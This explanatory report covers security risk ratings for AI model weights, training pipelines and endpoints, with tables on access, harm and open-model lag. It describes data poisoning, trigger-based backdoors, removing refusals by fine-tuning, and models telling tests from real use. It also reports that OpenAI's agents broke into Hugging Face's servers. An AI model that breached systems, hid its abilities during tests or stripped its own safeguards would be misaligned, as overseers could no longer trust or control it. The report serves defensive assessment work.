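# Assessing security risk to AI model weights, training pipelines and serving endpoints

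## What is protected and how a risk rating is built

A security risk assessment is a structured estimate of how someone might attack a system, how likely the attack is to succeed and how much harm would follow. Companies and government agencies have long made such estimates for ordinary computer networks. Developers of large AI models now make them for their models, which cost a great deal to train and may be dangerous if misused. RAND (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

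### From training data to a user's request

To build a language model, a developer first collects an enormous quantity of text, code and images, often by scraping public sources or buying from commercial aggregators. Training software feeds this data to the model in small pieces, compares the model's predictions with the real data, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its next predictions slightly more accurate. After this initial training, the developer refines the model for particular uses, a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. An attacker who wants to tamper with a model can therefore target late stages as well as early ones.

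The developer stores the finished numbers in files, which take up terabytes for the largest models. To offer the model to customers, the developer copies those files onto servers with specialised chips. A user's request travels over the internet to the servers, which use the numbers to compute an output and send it back, so the user never handles the files.

Three assets lie along this path. The model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. The training pipeline is the data, code, software packages, machines and people that produce the weights. The serving endpoint is the network interface and servers through which users send requests to a model and receive its outputs. These assets overlap. The pipeline writes the weights and the endpoint's servers hold a working copy of them, so an attack on one asset can give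 an attacker access to another.

A hypothetical developer has a model with 1 terabyte of weights, which 50 members of staff can read. One cloud company hosts all the developer's systems. The public can send requests to the model through an internet endpoint. The training code uses open-source packages that outsiders write and maintain.

Security specialists classify the losses an attacker could cause this developer by which of three properties the attack destroys, and all three apply to every asset. Confidentiality means only permitted people can read the asset, integrity means nobody alters it without permission, and availability means the people who need it can use it when they need it.

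| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An intruder copies the 1-terabyte file | An intruder swaps the file for an altered version | An intruder deletes the file and its backups |
| Training pipeline | A contractor leaks unpublished training code | An outsider plants training examples that change the model's behaviour (data poisoning) | An intruder shuts down the machines halfway through a training run |
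| Serving endpoint | One customer reads another customer's requests | An intruder on the server changes answers before users receive them | A flood of junk requests keeps customers from getting answers |

Defending one property can weaken another. Backups protect the invented developer against deletion, but each one is another file to guard, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers reach weights. Attackers can also combine attacks on different properties. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes disrupting a service to provide cover for a breach of confidentiality.

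### Vulnerability, threat and risk

People use these three words loosely in conversation, but confusing them leads to a wrong rating. The standard definitions come from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. NIST looks for weaknesses in procedures, management and relations with suppliers as well as in software. If nobody at the invented developer removes people from the list of 50 readers when they change jobs, that is a vulnerability, even if all the software works as intended. A threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm through the system, such as a criminal group using a flawed package to get into the training machines. Risk is a measure of how far the threat endangers someone, and NIST treats it as a function of how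 likely the threat is to occur and how much harm would result. A severe vulnerability can carry little risk if no attacker can reach it, so a score for a single software flaw, such as the 0-to-10 rating of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), is only an input to a risk rating.

NIST's scheme also covers accidents, floods and worn-out disks, but only deliberate attackers respond to defences. An attacker who meets a strong barrier may wait, bring more resources, change method or pick a weaker target. NIST calls this threat shifting. If the invented developer locks down its own offices, an attacker may turn to the cloud host, so the host's risk rating should go up even though nothing there has changed.

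Because so much depends on who is attacking, an assessor can't usefully say whether a model is secure without a threat model. This is a statement of what the defender is protecting, who might attack it, what access and resources the attacker has, and which outcomes the defender wants to prevent. For example, the invented developer might want to prevent its weights from being copied by a criminal group that starts with access only to the public endpoint and can spend a few months on the attack.

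### The three-factor rating

The rating combines three judgements, which fit together as follows:

risk = f(harm, likelihood)

likelihood = g(starting access, capability)

Harm is the damage a successful attack would do. Starting access is what the attacker can reach before the attack begins, such as the public endpoint, an employee's account or a desk inside the cloud company. Capability is the skill, money, time and equipment the attacker brings, which RAND grades on a five-step scale of operational capacity. The functions f and g are usually lookup tables or expert judgement. NIST's basic model does not specify how to combine the values, though the guide includes sample tables.

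Access and capability have to describe the same attacker. They partly substitute for each other, since an employee who can already read the weights needs little technical skill to copy them, while an outsider needs a great deal. Combining the access of the 50 readers with the skill of a foreign intelligence service in one rating would be a mistake unless the service can bribe or blackmail a reader. RAND lists bribery and blackmail among its attack vectors (the techniques that move an attacker closer to the goal).

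The three factors rearrange NIST's older scheme somewhat. NIST bases the likelihood of a deliberate attack on the attacker's intent, capability and targeting. It covers access under the background conditions that make an attack easier or harder, such as the size and vetting of the population with access. Making access a separate factor makes sense for AI models, because someone who can read the weights has far more access than someone who can only use the endpoint. But the three factors leave out intent, so whoever writes the threat model has to account for it by choosing attackers who have a reason to act. Otherwise the assessment will fill up with attacks that nobody wants to carry out.

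NIST's sample table is a reasonable default for combining harm and likelihood into a risk rating. Likelihood here means the chance that the event occurs and does harm within a stated period, such as the next year. The table below puts high and very high likelihood in one column because NIST's results are the same for both.

| Harm | Risk at high or very high likelihood | Risk at moderate likelihood | Risk at low likelihood | Risk at very low likelihood |
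|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Suppose a hobbyist with ordinary skills and no inside access wants to steal the invented developer's weights. The harm would be very high but the likelihood is very low, so the risk is low according to the table. The same hobbyist could rent a tool and flood the public endpoint for an hour. That is very likely to work, but the harm is low, so the risk is again low. If one of the 50 readers wanted to sell the weights, the harm would be just as high as in the hobbyist's theft. The reader already has access, but moving a terabyte out of the building may set off an alarm, so the likelihood is moderate and the risk is high. These inputs are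 also invented. Ranking the cases by harm alone would give both thefts the same priority, while ranking them by likelihood alone would put the flood first.

The risk level in each cell of the table is no higher than the harm level. NIST gives this as a general rule for single events but warns that it can fail when events accumulate, because many moderate risks may add up to a higher one. For example, twenty one-hour outages in a month do more than low harm to a company that sells access to its model, even if each outage alone would be rated low.

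Other ways of combining the factors can give poor results. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9 and takes the average. The factors include the attackers' skill and their "opportunity", which scores 0 if the attack needs full access or expensive resources and 9 if it needs no access or resources. Averaging lets a high score on one factor offset a low score on another. An attack with 0 for opportunity and 9 on everything else averages 7.875, which OWASP classes as high likelihood, even though hardly anyone may be able to attempt it. Attacks often require access, so a sensible g should treat it as a precondition. OWASP lets users reweight the factors, and its page opens with a disclaimer that people have argued for years about how to weight attacker skill.

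OWASP's worked example also shows that a risk rating depends on whose harm is counted. The likelihood averages 4.375 (medium). The technical impact averages 7.25 (high), because the attacker obtains all the data, but the business impact averages only 2.25 (low). Since OWASP prefers to use business impact when the analyst knows it, the final severity is low. That may be right for a shop's website, but the developer's own losses are a poor measure of risk for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because most of the damage would fall on other people. NIST's definition of harm is the better starting point here because it includes harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation.

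The resulting risk rating is a judgement rather than a measurement. NIST describes its likelihood values as scores that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, and cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments. Two competent analysts may well differ by a step on any of the three factors, which can change the risk level they read from the table.

### Where the approach comes from

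The oldest layer is general risk assessment. NIST's current guide, published in September 2012 to replace a 2002 edition, covers information systems of every sort. Catalogues of attacks specific to AI came next. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, began ATLAS in October 2020. The July 2026 version sorts attackers' techniques under 16 tactics, or goals. One of these, "AI Model Access", ranges from use of a public interface to full knowledge of a model's internals. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE built the catalogue because traditional security models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. It also reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from the latest phase of work and a move to monthly releases, so any fixed list of attacks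 on AI dates quickly. ATLAS records what attackers can do or have done, but not which attackers could use a given technique against a given developer. RAND's 2024 report addressed that question for model weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 attack vectors, and rated how feasible each would be for attackers of different capacity. They used those ratings to define five security levels, each a set of defences meant to stop attackers of a given capacity.

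### What RAND's report covers and leaves out

RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of the weights of frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Mimicry includes distillation, in which someone trains one model on the outputs of another to reproduce some of its abilities, so the scope includes some threats at the serving endpoint.

RAND gave two reasons for the choice, one of which was risk. The weights concentrate everything that went into the model, including training runs with reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips all of that and needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which they may be able to infer from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly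 750 words).

The other reason was that weights are easier to protect. Many engineers need to know a model's architecture, and it is simple enough that one of them could memorize it. Training data often comes from publicly accessible sources. Weights are large, and most people who work with them do not need to read the whole file, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying.

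The argument from risk strongly supports treating weights as the most valuable thing to steal. The argument from feasibility concerns where defence is easiest, so it is not evidence that the other dangers are smaller. RAND acknowledged the importance of several topics it did not cover: the confidentiality of architecture, training data and source code, the integrity and availability of the model, the misuse of legitimate access to the endpoint, and plans for limiting the damage after weights are stolen. It also excluded models whose weights are not critical to secure, and noted that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published it.

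Two researchers from the 2024 report have since helped to define more broadly what needs protection. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what the field should work on. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets first in importance, and rules for what AI agents may do in outside systems third. The paper also treats data poisoning as a danger and proposes threat models for AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on. It is evidence of what specialists worry about, but provides little evidence of how often such attacks happen. Several of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services.

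Suppose an attacker slips malicious code into one of the invented developer's open-source packages. If the code copies the weights to an outside server, the attack is a theft through the supply chain, and RAND's feasibility ratings apply to it. If the code instead alters the training data so that the finished model misbehaves on cue, no weights are stolen, so the attack falls outside the 2024 boundary and RAND's ratings do not cover it. The attacker's access and skill could be identical in both cases, but the harm differs.

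## Rating the harm a successful attack would do

The malicious package at the invented developer would hurt different people depending on what it did. If it stole the weights, somebody could use the model to attack strangers, while altered training data would harm the developer's own customers. A single harm score would hide this difference, so it is better to rate each kind of harm separately and pair each rating with the likelihood of the attack that causes that harm.

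### Five kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | Main asset it follows from | Other routes | Who suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a model freed from its safeguards | Model weights | Trick requests sent to the serving endpoint | The public |
| Loss of a commercial or national lead | Model weights | Stolen research know-how, distillation through the endpoint | The developer or its country |
| Corrupted behaviour that reaches every user | Training pipeline | An altered weights file | Users and the people their work affects |
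| Exposure of users' data | Serving endpoint | Personal details in the training data | Users |
| Loss of service | Serving endpoint | A deleted weights file | Customers who depend on the model |

A commercial model's safeguards include its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters, monitoring and account bans around the endpoint. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the endpoint's protections and can also remove the safety training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. People already remove refusals from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the slang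 for this treatment, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The harm rating for a theft should therefore start from what the model can do without safeguards, however reliably it refuses dangerous requests at the public endpoint.

Losing a lead harms the developer or its country and benefits a rival. RAND's figures for training costs roughly show how much money a thief saves. A government might rate theft by a rival state as very high harm even if nobody misuses the model, but the public may lose little when one company's product leaks to a competitor.

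If an attacker plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a chosen trigger), every copy the developer serves will contain it. The harm grows with the number of users and with what they let the model do. A developer that runs its own endpoint can replace the model for everyone at once, but Tse and colleagues note that fixes to an open-weight model work only if the developers who build on it adopt them.

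Data exposure and loss of service resemble the harms companies already rate for ordinary websites. An assessor can count the people affected, judge how sensitive their requests were, and multiply the hours of outage by the hourly cost. Misuse is much harder to rate because the damage depends on what someone manages to do with the model afterwards. To rate it, assessors rely on tests of the model's dangerous capabilities.

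### How capability tests feed the rating

The assessor starts with a harmful outcome, such as an untrained person producing a dangerous virus, and breaks it into the tasks that person would have to complete. Tests then measure how well the model does those tasks, or how much better people do them with the model than without it. The assessor has to judge how much more likely or damaging the outcome becomes when the tasks are done better. Developers often express this judgement as a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards or security are needed.

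Harm ratings often depend on what testing could not rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not exclude that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Zhang (2026) recounts in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that it might soon be difficult or impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached the company's next threshold. The cautious response is to rate the harm as if the model has the ability. The rating then partly reflects the limits of the tests, and a model can receive a higher rating without anyone having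 shown that it does more damage.

A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. Zhang's thesis cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but not to be safe. A model may score low because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. The best evidence of the harm a theft could do comes from testers who attack the model's safeguards as a thief would, for example by retraining the model on harmful material. Tse and colleagues treat ordinary question-and-answer tests as a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, and think simulated tampering gives a better idea of the upper bound.

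### Biology: computer tasks and laboratory work

The gap between a test score and real harm is easiest to see in biology, where researchers have tested novices both at a computer and at a laboratory bench.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on hard problems relevant to biological weapons. Some could use several leading language models from 2025, and the others had only the internet. The problems came from eight test sets, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments, and people could spend up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four test sets that allowed the comparison, though the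 experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

All of this happened on a computer. Making a virus also takes manual skill, such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination, that a written test can't measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial of that skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the novices had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the novices, 77 could use the internet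 and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so the trial is more relevant to stolen weights than a test of an ordinary commercial product would be.

The primary result was null. The researchers had decided in advance to count how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), perhaps partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

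That does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a large reduction or a rise from 6.6% to about 17%. Some secondary results were better for the group with models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of that group succeeded, against 55.3% of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

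The trial and the computer study used models of the same generation, so better models can't explain the contrast between their results. The contrast is good evidence that a large gain on written tasks may shrink or disappear in laboratory work. An assessor who relied on written tests alone would probably have overestimated the harm novices could do with mid-2025 models. The trial is less informative about a theft today because its models are older, its laboratory was fully equipped, and participants didn't have to acquire materials or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

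The participants also differ from the people who would hold stolen weights. A group that can steal a terabyte from a guarded company and run it on specialised hardware is unlikely to consist of novices. It may employ trained biologists, who can spot a wrong DNA sequence and ask better questions. Trials with novices are therefore relevant to a theft mainly if the thief publishes or sells the weights. If a state keeps the weights to itself, Anthropic's uncertainty about state programmes is the more relevant finding, though much less precise.

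### Cyber: single skills and whole attacks

Cyber tests can come closer to the real activity because real cyberattacks also take place on computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks that test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They range from tasks that a technically minded non-specialist can solve to tasks that usually take ten or more years of experience. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

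The institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the same range in July 2026 with the US models' safeguards switched off. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, and that the two best finished the whole attack in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

These results support a high harm rating for small, poorly defended networks. They are weaker evidence about a bank or a power company. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The range was built with a path to the goal, has no active defenders, and doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. Completing a range doesn't show how much a victim would lose, since that depends on what the network controls. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell from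 the trajectory alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long task.

### Counterfactual harm

A test score describes what a model can do. The harm of stealing it depends on what the thief could already do without it:

added harm = harm possible with the stolen model − harm possible with the best tool the attacker already has

This difference is the counterfactual harm. For misuse, the best tool already available will often be an open-weight model with its refusals removed. It could also be the developer's own endpoint, if the attacker can get past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the novices who used models in the computer study had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

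The subtraction differs for the other harms. Downloading an open model doesn't let anyone read the invented developer's customer records or shut down its service, so those ratings stay the same however good open models become. Better open models do shrink the developer's lead over competitors, but a state with strong developers of its own starts from their private models rather than from the best open one.

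The added harm from misuse shrinks faster when open models lag less behind closed ones, whose weights stay with their developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, measured this lag from January to May 2026 with an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in its analysis of 2023 to 2025. It rises to six months if the open model's score must be strictly higher. The average gap in ability was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 and its GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

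For cyber, AISI put open models' lag behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months. The leading open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI, matched closed models that were four months older on narrow tasks and nearly seven months older on the range. The institute puts less weight on the range result because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, open models had been 6 to 10 months behind. A lag of months matters a good deal when abilities grow quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

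Now suppose a criminal group steals the invented developer's model, which is the most capable in the world when it comes out. If open models catch up after L months and the thief strikes d months after release, the thief has L − d months with an ability that nobody can download. The advantage also narrows during that time. If it narrows steadily, and harm is proportional to the size of the advantage multiplied by how long it lasts, the later theft does this fraction of the harm of a theft on release day:

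(1 − d/L)²

The table compares a theft on release day with one three months later.

| Assumed lag | Head start, theft on release day | Head start, theft three months later | Added harm of the later theft, relative to release day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average, AISI's low figure for cyber) | 4 months | 1 month | 6% |
| 6 months (Epoch AI's stricter rule) | 6 months | 3 months | 25% |
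| 7 months (AISI's high figure for cyber) | 7 months | 4 months | 33% |

The answer depends heavily on the lag. Epoch AI's estimate is four months or six depending entirely on how strictly it defines catching up, and using six instead of four makes the later theft four times as harmful relative to the first. If each step on the assessor's harm scale covers a tenfold difference, only the four-month lag would justify lowering the rating a full step, from very high to high. In the earlier example of an employee selling the weights, where the likelihood was moderate, that step would lower the risk from high to moderate in NIST's sample table. An assessor who thinks the lag could be six or seven months should leave the harm rating at very high.

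Treating the thief's advantage as narrowing steadily is a simplification, because open models improve in jumps. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 and its successor K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. The advantage may hardly change between such releases, and then much of it disappears on the day of the next one. The thief also needs time to use the model. If a weapons project takes a year, a four-month head start lets the thief finish sooner, but it does not enable a project the thief could never otherwise have attempted.

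### When an average lag is the wrong baseline

Public estimates probably understate the gap. Epoch AI gives two reasons. First, open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Second, leading companies don't always release their best models. Weights exist before a product launch, so a thief who takes an unreleased model gets the whole lag plus the time until release.

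A more serious objection is that attackers need particular skills. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. The test gives credit for partial progress, from triggering a crash up to running any code the attacker likes on the target's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading US models' average as about 76%. Kimi K3 gained full control over what code runs on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on 20. Someone who stole one of those closed models in July 2026 would have gained an ability that Kimi K3 did not show at all. The results are preliminary and cover one piece of software, but they show that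 an average score can hide a large difference in the skill an attacker needs to do damage.

Later estimates also show open models further behind in cyber than in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models in December. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 led the open models on cyber but still trailed by six to seven months. The gap may be smaller in biology. Zhang's thesis reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge in August 2025. Assessors should therefore measure the harm of a theft against the best open model in the skill that the threat model is about.

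Open developers may also decide to withhold a dangerous skill, so the lag for that skill could last indefinitely. Z.AI cited the potential for misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work at Z.AI, recommend suspending a release if a model crosses a red line. They also describe removing hazardous material from the training data as one of the most durable defences, since a later user can't reactivate what the model never learned, although an attacker can still supply the missing information in a request. If the best open developers filtered their biology data and a closed developer didn't, stealing the closed model could add as much biological harm after two years as on the first day.

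Every time open models improve, the next theft appears to add little harm, even though the total harm an attacker could do has grown. Tse and colleagues make the same point about successive open releases, each of which may look acceptable alone. Counterfactual harm is the right quantity for deciding how much to spend on guarding one set of weights, but an assessor should also record the absolute level of harm, because counterfactual harm is a poor guide to how dangerous the world has become.

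### Whether wide access helps defenders

The harm rating has so far treated every capable model in circulation as a tool for attackers. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter arguing that open-weight models also strengthen defence, because defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. CBS News reports, for example, that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that summer, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its analysis of the attack as an attack. If defenders gain this much, open models reduce the damage that any stolen model can do, and the harm rating should fall further.

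Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed with the letter and thought it at least as likely that open models would make safeguards harder to develop. Zhang's thesis gives a more specific reason for doubt: an attacker needs only one working method, while a defender has to guard against all of them and may not trust an unreliable AI tool inside an important system. It also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. The Hugging Face case shows that open models can be useful after a breach, but not which side gains more overall. Much depends on how long open models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

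Even if the companies are right, their argument is about publication, so it does little to lower the rating for a secret theft. A thief who keeps the weights private does not help defenders, who may not know which new abilities to prepare for. If the thief posts the weights online, defenders can use them, but so can attackers who could not have stolen them.

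## Who can reach weights, training data and endpoints

The likelihood of each of these harms depends partly on the attacker's starting access. At the invented developer, a stranger with a web browser has the least access, and an administrator who can copy every file in the company has the most. An assessor can rank these people by access and rate each attack from the level where it starts.

### The access ladder

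| Who | Model weights | Training pipeline | Serving endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Can only infer things about them from outputs | Can publish pages or code that the developer may collect | Can send requests |
| Paying user with fine-tuning or token probabilities | Learns more from each request and can adjust a private version without seeing the file | Can supply training examples for that private version | Can usually send many more requests |
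| Customer running the model on its own machines | Can usually copy and modify them | No special access | Controls its own servers, not the developer's |
| Employee who can use but not read the weights | Can run the model through an internal tool | Can change code or data if the job requires it | Can use internal versions |
| Employee who can read the weights | Can copy the file | Can change code or data if the job requires it | Can use internal versions |
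| System administrator | Can copy, replace or delete the file | Can alter code, data and machines | Can read requests, change answers or stop the service |
| Cloud host or vendor | Host can reach the machines that hold them; a vendor reaches what its work requires | Same | Same |
| Anyone, once the developer publishes the weights | Can download, copy and modify them | No access, because data and code usually stay private | Can run a separate copy without the developer's safeguards |

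Some endpoints let paying customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples). Some also return token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Both features give customers more access to the model than ordinary answers do, but neither gives them the weights file.

The ladder is only roughly in order. A customer that runs the model on its own machines can't alter the training data but can usually copy the weights, which most of the developer's employees can't do. Assessors should therefore rate access to each asset separately and note whether a person can change the asset or only read or use it.

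The easiest way for a developer to limit access is to let staff use the weights without being able to read them. RAND recommends that even authorised staff work with the weights only through a copy-resistant interface. Its experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The invented developer's 50 readers would be too many for the first group. A good interface makes the disagreement less important, because most of the 50 would no longer be able to copy the file.

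RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but insiders can cause harm without being disloyal. Mistakes and careless habits account for a large portion of the risk, according to RAND. Recruiters can also lie about who they are. For example, an employee who thinks AI companies are too secretive might pass files to someone who claims to campaign for transparency but works for a foreign intelligence service. Because employers can't easily judge in advance which employees have a motive, the number of people with a given level of access is often a better guide to risk.

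The ranking of access levels should also include people with no account. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

A cloud host can reach the weights through the machines that run the model. Encrypting the stored file gives little protection while the model is running, because ordinary chips must decrypt the weights to use them. Other programs on the same machine may also be a danger. In January 2024 researchers revealed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let a malicious program read private data from a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights or users' responses. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a program uses it, would reduce how much a developer has to trust its host. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next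 step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production.

### Access in NIST's taxonomy

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning describe access differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current taxonomy, which separates what an attacker knows from what they can control.

A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send requests and read the outputs. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's weights but not its training data. By that definition, someone who steals the weights is a grey-box attacker, although Vassilev and colleagues also describe open-weight models as giving white-box access. The looser usage is reasonable for most purposes,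 because someone who holds the weights can calculate which changes to a request will produce the desired output, while a black-box attacker has to find them by trial and error or by using a substitute model.

For generative models, the taxonomy lists four capabilities:

- **Query access:** sending requests to the model. It is stronger if the endpoint returns token probabilities or lets the user adjust how the model generates its output.
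- **Training data control:** inserting or changing some of the training examples.
- **Resource control:** changing documents or web pages that the model will read while it is working.
- **Model control:** changing the model's parameters.

The list for predictive systems, such as image classifiers, also includes control of the source code. That entry is also useful for language models, because outsiders write some of the packages in the invented developer's training code. The remaining entries on the list cover the attacker's control over test inputs and training labels.

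NIST doesn't rank people by access, so matching its categories to the ladder takes some judgement.

| Who | Knowledge | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Black-box | Query access; some training data or resource control through public web pages |
| Paying user with fine-tuning or token probabilities | Black-box, with richer outputs | Query access; limited model control through fine-tuning |
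| Customer running the model on its own machines | Grey-box | Query access; model control over its own copy |
| Employee who can use but not read the weights | Grey-box if they know the architecture | Query access; others depend on the job |
| Employee who can read the weights | Grey-box or white-box | Query access; model control over any copy they take |
| System administrator | Up to white-box | Potentially all |
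| Cloud host or vendor | Up to white-box | Whatever the systems it hosts or services allow |
| Anyone, once the developer publishes the weights | Grey-box | Query access and model control over their own copies |

Two groups rank higher in the mapping than their place on the ladder would suggest. A fine-tuning customer has some control over the model without seeing its weights, and may be able to use that control to remove the model's refusals. An anonymous outsider may have some control over the training data. Dataset publishers sometimes distribute lists of web addresses rather than the pages themselves, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and replace their content. An assessor who rated this outsider's access as minimal in every category would miss the attack.

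The taxonomy is less useful for assessing theft, because Vassilev and colleagues leave conventional break-ins to other taxonomies and concentrate on attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. An administrator can steal the weights without any such attack, by copying the file.

### How exposure changes between five environments

RAND considered five environments in which a developer has to protect a model. The same weights may pass through all five, and different people can reach them in each.

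During training, customers have no access to the model. Those with access are mainly engineers, administrators, the cloud host and the suppliers of data and code. Many of them can change what the model learns, so tampering is a greater concern here than in the later environments. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. RAND warns that a developer may accidentally keep some without anyone knowing they exist.

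In the research environment, staff fine-tune and study large trained models. This is probably where the most people want to read the weights directly, and where they are most likely to make temporary copies and forget them. Other organisations have lost sensitive data through such copies. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel on a laptop, which a thief stole.

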